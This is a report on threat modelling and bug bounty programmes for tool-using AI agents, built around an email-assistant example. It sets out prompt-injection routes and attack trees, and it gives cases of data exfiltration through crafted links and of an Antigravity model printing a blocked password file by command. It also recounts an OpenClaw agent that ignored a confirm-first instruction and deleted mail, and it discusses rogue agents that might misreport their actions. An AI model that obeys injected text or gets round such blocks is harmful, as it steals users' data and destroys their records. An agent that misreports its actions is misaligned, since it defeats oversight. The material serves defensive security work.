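# Threat modelling and bug bounty programmes as safeguards for deployed AI agents

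## AI agents, prompt injection and the two safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task for a user, choosing and taking actions over several steps. Threat modelling and bug bounty programmes are two ways of finding security flaws in such a system. In threat modelling, the people responsible for a product work out on paper what could go wrong with it and what to do about it. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws in its product. Software companies used both practices long before AI agents existed. Flaws can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can send a payment, delete a record or forward a confidential file as well as give a bad answer.

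### How an agent acts

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. This includes assistants that run code and agents that browse the web or write software.

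An assistant might have three tools, one that reads the user's email, one that searches the user's files and one that sends messages. The user types, "Daniel wants the dates of the March workshop. Find them and answer him." OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides what happens next into five steps. The application (the ordinary program around the model) sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools, with what each does and what inputs it takes. The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the file search and supplies the search words "March workshop". The application runs the search. It then sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. The model returns either a final answer or another tool call, here one that names the sending tool and supplies Daniel's address and a drafted reply. The loop repeats for as many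 calls as the task needs.

The model only produces text, and the application, which controls access to the mailbox, decides whether to act on it. A programmer can therefore add a check at that point, such as a list of permitted recipients or a box that the user must tick. But the loop also has a weakness, because the application adds whatever a tool returns, including an email from a stranger, to the text from which the model produces its next step.

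Until recently, developers had to write separate code for every connection between a model and a data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced an open standard for these connections in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. Under MCP, a small program called a server offers a set of tools, and any agent with a matching client can use them. The protocol specifies the message format but leaves much of the security to whoever builds the server. For example, authorisation is optional, and a server that the user has approved can often gain new abilities without a new request for consent.

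### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. The application joins its own instructions and the outside content into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all of it. In his example, a job candidate adds a hidden line to a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application, and the model may treat that line as an order. Filtering out known phrases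 does little good, since an attacker can keep rewording the order. He thinks prompt injection will probably never be prevented as completely as SQL injection.

Developers label each passage to show whether it came from the application, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give no authority to text from tools. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined what happens to those labels inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When text written in the style of a user was labelled as tool output, the classifiers still mostly identified it as user text, so style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where this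 confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. This is a correlation, though a strong one, and it fits David C's account.

The failure needs no malice. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, show a simulated email client whose instructions are to summarise messages and never to obey requests inside them. A friendly email about a team-building event asks the recipient to send back a confirmation. The model sends it. To measure the weakness, they take a task *s*, some data *d* and a stray instruction *x*, and compare what a model *g* does when *x* sits among the data with what it does when *x* sits among the instructions:

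sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures how much two sets of outputs differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that ignores the boundary between instructions and data behaves the same way in both cases and scores zero. In one test item, the model must judge the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has followed an instruction in the data. None of the models tested separated instructions from data well, but those models date from 2024.

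Newer models resist prompt injection better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (November 2026) used a team of cooperating AI agents to write hostile text for 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 tries at each. The attacker's aim was always an arbitrary tool call that need not do harm. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted in 66 of the 100 tasks. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so the result measures the model's own resistance to a persistent attacker, and a finished product with those defences on might do better.

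### Attacks on the user, attacks on the rules, and plain mistakes

Prompt injection exploits this confusion. An attacker places text in content that the agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from an unknown sender, contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them to an outside address. After the application fetches the mail, the model outputs a call to the search tool and then a call to the sending tool. The application carries out both calls because they are well formed. The user typed nothing wrong and may see only a normal summary.

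The Frontier Model Forum's brief uses almost the same example to explain the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three. Removing one, for instance by allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients, makes the theft much harder but also makes the assistant less useful.

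A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules. Someone who coaxes the email assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter that its maker trained it to refuse has jailbroken it, and the victims, if there are any, are other people. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The confusion is understandable because the two categories overlap. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to defeat the safety training, and an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or its user. If a customer types text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, that is an injection, sometimes called a direct one, and it breaks the shop's rules without touching the model's safety training. For agents, the greater worry is indirect injection,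 which arrives in an email, a web page or a file, since the attacker needs no access to the agent. Companies also treat jailbreaks and injections differently in their bounty programmes. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers the hijacking of a user's agent by a third party's text but excludes jailbreaks.

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before it acted on her email. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's entry in a public incident database, *Meta AI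 Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Weeks of trouble-free testing had misled Yue about how the agent would behave.

Long tasks make such errors more likely. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing all 20 steps without one is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

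### Threat modelling and bug bounties

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles by practitioners, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Equinor's *Threat Modeling*, the Norwegian energy company's guide for its own developers, adopts this definition. A "representation" may be a diagram, a design document or a list of tools. The manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail or be abused, how the team will respond to each danger, and whether that response was good enough. For the email assistant, a team could note before writing any code that strangers can write to the inbox, and that the same model reads the inbox and controls the sending tool with no check in between.

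The main attraction of threat modelling is that the team needs only a description of the product, so it can start at the design stage, when changes are easier to make. The Threat Modeling Manifesto also recommends the practice throughout a system's life, which matters for agents because their tools change. If an MCP server gains the ability to delete files, the previous month's threat model is out of date. The weakness of threat modelling is that the team can list only the dangers it thinks of, and a diagram can't show how often a particular model will follow malicious instructions in a particular email.

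A bug bounty programme needs something outsiders can attack, so most begin at or after release and stay open while the product is in use. The hunters usually have no design documents. They approach the assistant much as a criminal would, by sending it emails and watching what it does, and are paid only for flaws they can demonstrate. A vulnerability disclosure programme lets anyone report a flaw but doesn't pay for reports. Red teaming falls between threat modelling and bounties. Staff or contractors attack the system with the owner's permission, often shortly before release, with a fixed budget and a list of goals, and are paid for their time whether or not they find anything.

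For the email assistant, threat modelling would identify the danger of a stranger's message at the design stage, red teamers would test that attack on a working version, and bounty hunters would keep testing it after the public release. Bounty hunters would be much less likely to catch what happened to Yue, because they look for flaws they can trigger on demand, and it is hard to demonstrate that an agent loses an instruction once in several weeks. Someone reviewing the design could have asked what happens if the agent loses the instruction.

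### What "effective" could mean

Someone who calls threat modelling or a bug bounty programme effective may mean that it finds flaws, that it gets flaws fixed, or that it prevents harm. Either practice can find flaws without getting them fixed, or get them fixed without preventing harm.

The number of flaws found is the easiest result to count, but it is hard to interpret. A threat model may correctly state that a stranger's email can trigger the agent's sending tool, even though nobody has shown that the attack works on the model in use. A bounty report includes a demonstration, but a model's output varies from run to run, and people may disagree about whether an attack that works one time in ten counts as a flaw. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails. Totals also depend on how hard people look, so a long list of flaws may reflect a carelessly built product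 or a thorough search.

It is harder to define what counts as a fix for an agent than for a database. Suppose a hunter reports the hidden paragraph that an attacker used to steal the user's mail. The company can train the model to refuse that wording and others like it, but an unknown number of rewordings will still work. Or it can restrict the sending tool to approved recipients, which blocks that route however the attacker phrases the request. The company's records might mark the report as resolved in either case.

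Users care about whether a safeguard prevents harm, but nobody can observe prevented harm directly. To know that a bounty prevented a theft, one would have to know that a criminal would otherwise have found and used the same flaw before the company found it. The nearest substitute is to compare similar products with and without the safeguard, or the same product before and after the safeguard was introduced.

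The available evidence is mostly about finding vulnerabilities rather than preventing harm. Case studies of threat modelling list the threats that a team identified, and payment records show how many valid reports a company bought and for how much. Competitions measure how often attackers succeed during the event. Incident reports record harm, but only harm that the existing safeguards failed to prevent, so they leave out attacks that good threat modelling had already ruled out.

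## How to build a threat model for an agent with tools

The Threat Modeling Manifesto poses four questions but does not prescribe a method for answering them. A team building the email assistant can start by listing what it must protect. It can then diagram how data moves through the system, identify the people and accidents that could cause harm, search the diagram for threats and trace the worst ones step by step. Finally, it can choose controls and record the remaining risk. An agent's diagram differs from that of ordinary software because the model decides where data will go while it runs. The risk estimates also differ, because an attacker can repeat an attack that usually fails with little effort.

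### What to protect and how the data moves

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide for teams that build on language models, recommends identifying assets, the things worth protecting, before considering attacks. The email assistant's obvious assets are the user's messages and files. The user's reputation is another asset, since recipients will believe the user wrote any message sent from the account. The mailbox also gives access to other accounts, because banks and shops send password reset links to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a hypothetical hostile email that asks the assistant to forward the user's password resets to the attacker and then delete them.

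Microsoft's guide also recommends that teams decide early which actions the system should never take. For the assistant, one such action might be permanently deleting mail. The team can enforce that rule without trusting the model by leaving permanent deletion out of its tools.

The team next draws a data-flow diagram, with boxes for programs, data stores and outside people, and arrows for the data that passes between them. It marks a trust boundary wherever an arrow connects parts that the team trusts to different degrees. In the email assistant, a stranger's message crosses one boundary when it enters the inbox and another when the application copies it into the prompt. The model's tool call crosses a third on its way to the application, and an outgoing email crosses a fourth. An ordinary diagram would probably omit the copying step, because it happens inside the company's own code, but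 Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. Microsoft also advises teams to draw the system as it actually runs, which may differ from the design documents.

In conventional software, the designers fix the routes in advance. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) points out that an agent's model chooses at run time which boundaries to cross, and that outside text can influence that choice. The assistant's designers may have pictured a user's question, a file search and a reply, but the model can also read a stranger's email, search the files for whatever the email mentions and send off the result. So the diagram needs an arrow for every tool call the model could make.

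Such diagrams grow quickly. Leath and Huang ran a scanner they had built, TITO, on the code of a sample agent with five tools. It listed 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. That is already more flows than most people could keep track of in a meeting. The scanner only reads code, so the nine threats are candidates that nobody had tried to exploit.

### Attackers, accidents and the agent itself

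Several kinds of attacker could target the email assistant. A stranger needs only the user's email address to try. A criminal who has taken over a colleague's account can write from an address that the assistant trusts. The maker of a connected tool can hide instructions in the tool's description, which the model reads when it decides which tool to call.

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a workflow from a security consultant, has teams write down what each attacker wants, using the "user story" format that product teams use for customers' wishes. For the assistant, one might read: "As a stranger, I want the assistant to send me a password reset link, so that I can empty the user's bank account." The format makes the team name a person, a goal and a harm. Schneider finds that a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to a vague analysis.

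The list should have a separate entry for accidents. Microsoft's guide includes users who overestimate the system, use it for purposes its makers didn't intend, or accept its mistakes without noticing them. Someone who relies on the assistant's summaries instead of reading their mail may miss a court date that a summary left out.

Some threats come from the agent itself. It may misread a request or lose an instruction, as Yue's agent did. The Frontier Model Forum adds the case of an agent that carries out a harmless request in a way the user did not want. For example, the assistant might unsubscribe the user from a professional body when asked to clear up old newsletters. More speculatively, an agent might pursue aims of its own. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that older methods often do not account for an agent whose goals have drifted from their intended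 purpose, and gives the example of a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses.

Schneider proposes treating every agent in the system as a possible adversary, since it could go rogue or an attacker could turn it against its own user. He thinks teams usually forget the second case because a hijacked agent seems to be working normally. For each agent, the team lists what it can access and what privileges it has.

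Many controls work the same way whatever caused a bad action. If the application refuses to send mail outside the company, it refuses whether the call came from a stranger's text, a misunderstanding or the agent's own aims. The cause does matter for monitoring, because an agent that makes honest mistakes will usually leave them in plain view, whereas a hijacked or rogue agent might describe its actions misleadingly. The team should therefore take its log from the application, which carries out the calls, rather than from the agent's account. An approval box should likewise show the real recipient and the full text of the message, not the agent's summary.

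### What STRIDE finds and misses

Once the team has the diagram and the list of culprits, it looks for threats. The best-known aid is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a post by the security firm Bishop Fox. The letters stand for six kinds of threat, which Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* briefly defines. An older Microsoft table pairs each kind with the security property it violates. According to the same source, people who had to find threats in a diagram did much better with some structure than with open brainstorming.

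| Threat | Property it violates | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: a false claim of identity | Authentication | A stranger writes under the name of the user's manager |
| Tampering: unauthorised change to data | Integrity | Someone alters a shared file that the assistant will later search |
| Repudiation: denying an action | Non-repudiation | The user denies sending a message, and no log shows who wrote it |
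| Information disclosure: a leak | Confidentiality | The assistant forwards a contract to an outsider |
| Denial of service: crashing or overloading | Availability | Thousands of long emails use up the assistant's daily allowance |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining unauthorised rights | Authorisation | A stranger, who may only write to the inbox, gets the assistant to search the files |

The team considers which of the six STRIDE threats could occur at each element of the diagram. Microsoft's old illustration of repudiation is a person who says "I didn't send that email", which may be true once an agent can use the account.

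Schneider describes how an agent can pass such a review and still be easy to steal data from. The reviewer finds that the mailbox requires a login, that the document search filters its inputs, that only authorised staff can change the model's instructions and that each tool checks its permissions. Every component passes, yet a stranger's email can influence what the model searches for, and the results can leave through the sending tool, even though every component works as designed. Schneider thinks the main fault is checking the parts separately. If the reviewer applies the same six categories to the whole route from the inbox to the outgoing message, the theft shows up as information disclosure.

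Reviewers often match threats to the type of each system element, which is difficult with an agent. Bishop Fox observes that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, and that one part of the system may have reason to trust it while another should treat it as hostile.

The deletion of Yue's emails is harder to fit into STRIDE. Nobody forged an identity or gained new rights. Microsoft's definition of tampering covers only unauthorised changes, and the agent had permission to delete. A reviewer could stretch a category to cover the accident, but would have to think of the accident first. *ASTRIDE* (2025), a paper on automating the analysis, adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. Prompt injection fits there, but a lost instruction has no obvious place because it isn't an attack.

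### Lists and layers made for agents

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of ten risks for agents. The project's leaders say they designed the entries in response to real incidents, and they cite one for most of the ten. Several entries describe what a hostile email could do to the assistant, such as hijack its goal, misuse its tools, abuse its identity and privileges, or poison its memory. The supply-chain entry covers a malicious or compromised tool. Another covers people who approve a harmful action because the agent explained it well, and "Rogue Agents" covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The remaining three cover unexpected code execution, insecure messages between agents and failures that cascade through automated systems.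 They matter little for a lone assistant that runs no code, but would matter as soon as the company connected it to a second agent.

The OWASP list gives a team separate names for threats that STRIDE groups together. A successful attack through a stranger's email would be "elevation of privilege" under STRIDE and a goal hijack followed by tool misuse under OWASP, which suggests two different places to intervene. But a team can't use a general list to determine which of the ten threats is worst for its product.

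MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS, which records the tactics and techniques of attackers against AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques such as poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and stealing data through its tool calls. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE on 14 of these additions. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a project with industry partners. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, with a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. The project also prepared scripted attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot.

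For the email assistant, ATLAS is most useful once the team suspects a particular attack. A team worried that an attacker could use the sending tool to leak mail can look up that technique, read how others have used it and turn it into a test. ATLAS describes adversaries, so it does not help with an agent that deletes an inbox by mistake.

Huang's MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The layers are the model, the data, the framework that runs the agent, the infrastructure, the monitoring, the security and compliance controls, and the other agents and users around the system. It mainly helps teams notice parts of the system they had overlooked. The monitoring layer, for example, includes leaks through logs. If the email assistant's developers record every prompt to investigate attacks, the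 log will contain copies of the user's private mail, which a thief could steal without attacking the assistant. Microsoft's guide recommends this kind of logging, so a team that follows it creates a new asset to protect.

The framework is still changing. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which has ten layers in three domains, for open review. Neither Huang nor Sotiropoulos and colleagues compare teams that used their framework with teams that did not, so the case for both frameworks depends on the plausible idea that people overlook less when they have a longer checklist.

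### An attack tree with invented numbers

A list of threats does not show how they combine. An attack tree does. *ThreatForest* (2026), a paper on generating such trees automatically, traces the method to Bruce Schneier's work in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the team breaks it into smaller goals. Some of these must all happen, and others are alternatives, any one of which is enough. For theft from the email assistant, a small tree looks like this:

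```
GOAL: a stranger gets the user's private mail through the assistant

ALL of these must happen:
|
+-- The stranger's text reaches the model, by ANY of:
|     +-- an email to the user
|     +-- a shared file that the search returns
|
+-- The model treats the text as an instruction
|
+-- The assistant has access to the private mail
|
+-- The mail leaves the system, by ANY of:
      +-- the sending tool, to the stranger's address
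      +-- a link or image whose web address contains the data
```

Two of the four requirements are met by design, because anyone can write to the inbox and the assistant has to read mail to do its job. The defence therefore depends on the model resisting the stranger's text and on limiting the assistant's outbound channels.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one hostile email has a 10% chance of making the model call the sending tool with private mail and the stranger's address. All the numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

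1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model resists nine attacks in ten (*p* = 0.1), an attacker who sends 20 emails has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting it to leak at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

If the user must approve each outgoing message and stops 80% of the bad ones, the attacker's chance of success per email falls to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Over 20 emails, the chance of at least one success falls from 88% to 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. The attacker can get back to 88% by sending about 104 emails, roughly five times as many, which costs almost nothing. This is why Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure. Under the same assumptions, that filter would cut the chance over 20 emails to about 10%, but over a thousand emails the attacker would succeed 99% of the time.

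Approval protects more if a refusal has consequences. Each email in the example has a 2% chance of stealing mail, an 8% chance of being refused by the user, and a 90% chance of doing nothing. If the company blocks the attacker after the first refusal, the theft has to happen before then. The chance of that is at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 20%, however many emails the attacker sends. This limit depends on reporting and blocking, which an approval box alone doesn't provide.

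Users may also stop fewer than the assumed 80%. Willison's collection of notes, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a study Anthropic published in 2026, in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command slipped into a coding session. If the assistant's users refused at the same rate, at least one of 20 emails would succeed 84% of the time, barely less than with no approval step.

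A fixed list of permitted recipients prevents the sending tool from passing data to an attacker's address, however the attacker words the malicious email and however many they send. Data can still leak through the assistant's replies until the team also stops those replies from loading images or links that can carry it away.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that each email has the same, independent chance of success. This is partly right, because a model's response to the same text varies from run to run, but much of the uncertainty may lie in the wording. Suppose that one wording in ten always works and the other nine never do. An attacker who sends the same email 20 times then has a 10% chance of success, while one who sends 20 unrelated emails has the 88% chance that the formula gives.

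Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks as they went. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A team that tests its agent with a fixed set of hostile emails may therefore greatly underestimate the success rate of an attacker who sees what failed and tries something else. For such an attacker, *p* rises with each attempt, so the formula with a constant *p* understates the risk.

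The layers of defence are also not independent. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 assumes that the user is as likely to catch a clever attack as a clumsy one. The hostile text that persuades the model can also instruct it to give the outgoing message a dull, businesslike subject line, so the attacks that get past the model may be the ones that users are worst at noticing. Users also approve more messages when they are tired, but someone who has just refused one strange message may look harder at the next.

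The 88% and 33% figures are therefore useful for comparing designs but poor as forecasts. The zero on the permitted-recipient branch is more reliable because it does not depend on the attempts being independent. It does depend on the application's code being correct and on the stranger not controlling any address on the list.

### Two shortcut rules and the cases they miss

Drawing a tree for every feature takes time, and two rules of thumb are faster. One is to look for Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. These are three of the four conditions that must all hold in the tree above. The fourth is that the model obeys the stranger's text, and the rule in effect assumes it always will. That is pessimistic for a single email but fairly realistic for an attacker who keeps trying. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest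 of the three to remove, and notes that vendors have mostly fixed reported thefts by removing it.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant with no means of sending anything could still obey an email that told it to delete the user's correspondence with a lawyer. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the check to such damage. It recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without supervision.

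Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot" much like the assistant here. The developers could let it process mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data (for instance in a test environment), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta groups the recipient list and the human check together as ways to limit outgoing communication, but in the example above the human check leaves a 33% chance of theft over 20 emails, while the recipient list closes the branch. Meta does warn that a user may confirm blindly.

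Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy input with the ability to change things, which can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters, so an agent without access to such systems could only act somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because developers have to judge which systems are sensitive. For example, a bot that reads customers' public comments and posts replies under a shop's name holds no secrets, so whether it passes depends on whether its developers think of the shop's public account as sensitive. They should, because an attacker who took control of the bot could announce a false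 product recall.

The deletion of Yue's emails shows more clearly what Meta's rule fails to cover. Her agent worked in a real inbox, so it probably had all three of Meta's properties, and the rule would have called for supervision. But if the agent had been able to read only messages from her close colleagues, it would have had two properties and passed, and it could still have lost the instruction to ask first and deleted the mail. Meta lists agent mistakes among the dangers that the rule does not address.

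An assistant that can only read and summarise also passes both rules. Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to report that a regular supplier has changed its bank details. The assistant includes this in the morning summary, and the user, who trusts the summary, pays the next invoice into the stranger's account. The agent called no dangerous tool, because the user made the payment. Meta counts misinformation in an answer among the less serious results of prompt injection, but for a company that pays large invoices it might be the most expensive one.

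### Choosing controls and recording what remains

The Frontier Model Forum divides controls into deterministic ones, which are fixed rules in ordinary software, and probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text. In the tree, probabilistic controls lower the chance that the model obeys the stranger, while deterministic controls can close a branch. Microsoft's guide recommends both. It suggests marking outside content as untrusted, which makes the model less likely to obey it, and giving each agent the least privilege it needs, which limits what the agent can reach if it does obey.

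A fixed rule can still have a gap. Schneider has teams attack every control on paper by asking what happens if someone bypasses it, misconfigures it or knows about it and adapts. Willison describes a case from July 2026 where such questions might have helped. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could open a web address only if the user had typed it or a search had returned it. This rule prevented an attacker from having Claude build an address out of the user's private data. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul made a website with a link for every letter of the alphabet and told visiting AI systems to spell out their user's name by clicking the links. The sequence of clicks gave him the name, and further steps gave him the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links.

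Teams rarely have time for every control, so they need to rank threats. MAESTRO ranks them by likelihood and impact, as risk managers traditionally do. Microsoft argues that multiplying the two is misleading at scale, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It suggests prioritising threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the kind of response. People can handle rare, severe failures by hand, while frequent ones need automatic controls. This corrects a real bias, although a smaller company may find it less helpful. In Leath and Huang's work, TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, and a team with dozens of high-impact threats still needs a way to decide which to deal with first.

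Auditors may press for a different order. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents with about fifty requirements, and in May 2026 OWASP published a table linking them to its ten risks. Schneider repeats the document's warning that a link means a requirement is relevant to a risk, not that it is sufficient to address it. He also points out that the standard does not require a switch that shuts down a compromised agent. A team that wants one can use the attack tree to justify it, and should record the reason so that nobody later removes the switch as unnecessary.

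The last step is to record the risks that the controls leave open. For the email assistant with a recipient list and no external images, these might include false information in summaries, theft through a colleague's hijacked account, and accidental deletion of mail that the user can restore for 30 days. Each risk needs an owner and a reason for accepting it. Microsoft describes such leftover risk as an expected property of systems whose behaviour varies, not as an engineering failure. It also says that a team should reconsider any feature it can't defend without unacceptable harm to somebody.

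### When the agent changes after release

Suppose the company later gives the email assistant a tool that opens web pages. Those pages are a new source of strangers' text, and an attacker can now steal private data by getting the assistant to put it in the address of a page it opens. The recipient list still works perfectly, but the attacker no longer needs the sending tool. If the new route succeeds 10% of the time, 20 attempts again give the attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

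The company may not know that a tool has changed, because under MCP someone else may run the server. Schneider recommends storing a cryptographic hash of each tool's description (a short code that changes if the text does) and asking for fresh approval when the hash no longer matches. He notes that a server will still pass this check if it changes what the tool does but keeps the description, so the team also has to restrict what the tool can reach.

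Memory weakens both shortcut rules. If the assistant keeps notes between tasks, a false claim from a stranger's email can stay in them after the user deletes the email. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can act on such a false premise indefinitely. Meta's rule applies within a session, so an attack can span two sessions that each comply. In the first, the assistant reads a stranger's web page and has no access to private data. In the second, it reads private mail and can send messages, and the only text from a stranger is in the note it saved the day before. The rule holds only if the team treats the agent's memory as untrusted input.

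Leath and Huang want to automate the review. Their scanner runs whenever a programmer proposes a change to the code, compares the threats before and after, and can block the change if it adds a serious one. A programmer who adds a tool immediately sees what new attack routes it opens. But because the scanner examines code, it would miss a new tool description on somebody else's server, a poisoned memory, or a provider's update to a model that keeps the same name.

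A new underlying model doesn't change the diagram or the tree, but it makes the numbers obsolete. The new model may resist hostile text better, but it may also find routes the old one never tried. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which the file-reading tools blocked access to a protected file containing passwords. The model, following the attacker's instructions, reasoned that it could print the file with a command instead. A less resourceful model might have stopped there, and the team might have recorded the file as safe. After a model update, the team has to repeat its tests for every line in the threat model that depends on how the model usually behaves. It also has to check that each fixed rule covers every tool that can reach the same data.

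## Case studies and trials of threat modelling

The team behind the email assistant now has a diagram, an attack tree and a list of accepted risks. Finding what the team overlooked requires comparing the threat model with an independent list of threats, as researchers have mostly done, or with the attacks that follow. Testing whether acting on a threat model prevents harm is harder, and a city government has made the best attempt.

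### How much a careful team misses

The clearest figures come from ordinary software. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2013) had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a publishing system for digital newspapers. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures of two and a half hours each, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had no more than two hours of training.

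Two security experts decided which threats in the STRIDE reference catalogue applied to the system. They then counted each team's correct threats (TP), incorrect threats (FP) and overlooked threats (FN), and calculated two ratios:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36, so most of the threats a team listed were correct, but it missed almost two thirds of those that applied. In a third year, another 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Precision was slightly lower at 0.76, as was recall at 0.31.

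Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them, so a team's confidence is poor evidence that its list is complete.

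Recall here measures how thoroughly the students used the catalogue. It leaves out any threat the catalogue lacks and counts a minor omission as much as a serious one. The study also had no group working without STRIDE, so it can't show whether the method beats unaided thinking. The security requirements that the third-year teams wrote before and after the analysis suggest that it may help. Beforehand, the teams assumed that the system would know who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess credentials, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. But there were only four teams, and by then they also knew the system better.

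### Checklists for AI systems

A team can apply a method carefully and still miss a whole kind of threat that the method doesn't cover. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, searched the literature for methods suited to generative AI and applied three of them to a small company's business system. The system resembles the email assistant. Its language models read customers' emails and PDF attachments and help write market reports for them.

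The researchers compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on language models, nine of which applied. Two of the methods covered four of the nine: prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and excessive use of computing resources. The third method, based on STRIDE, covered three and left out prompt injection, although the system reads email from outsiders. It did include "evasion" attacks, which manipulate a model's input, and a more generous marker might have given it credit for those.

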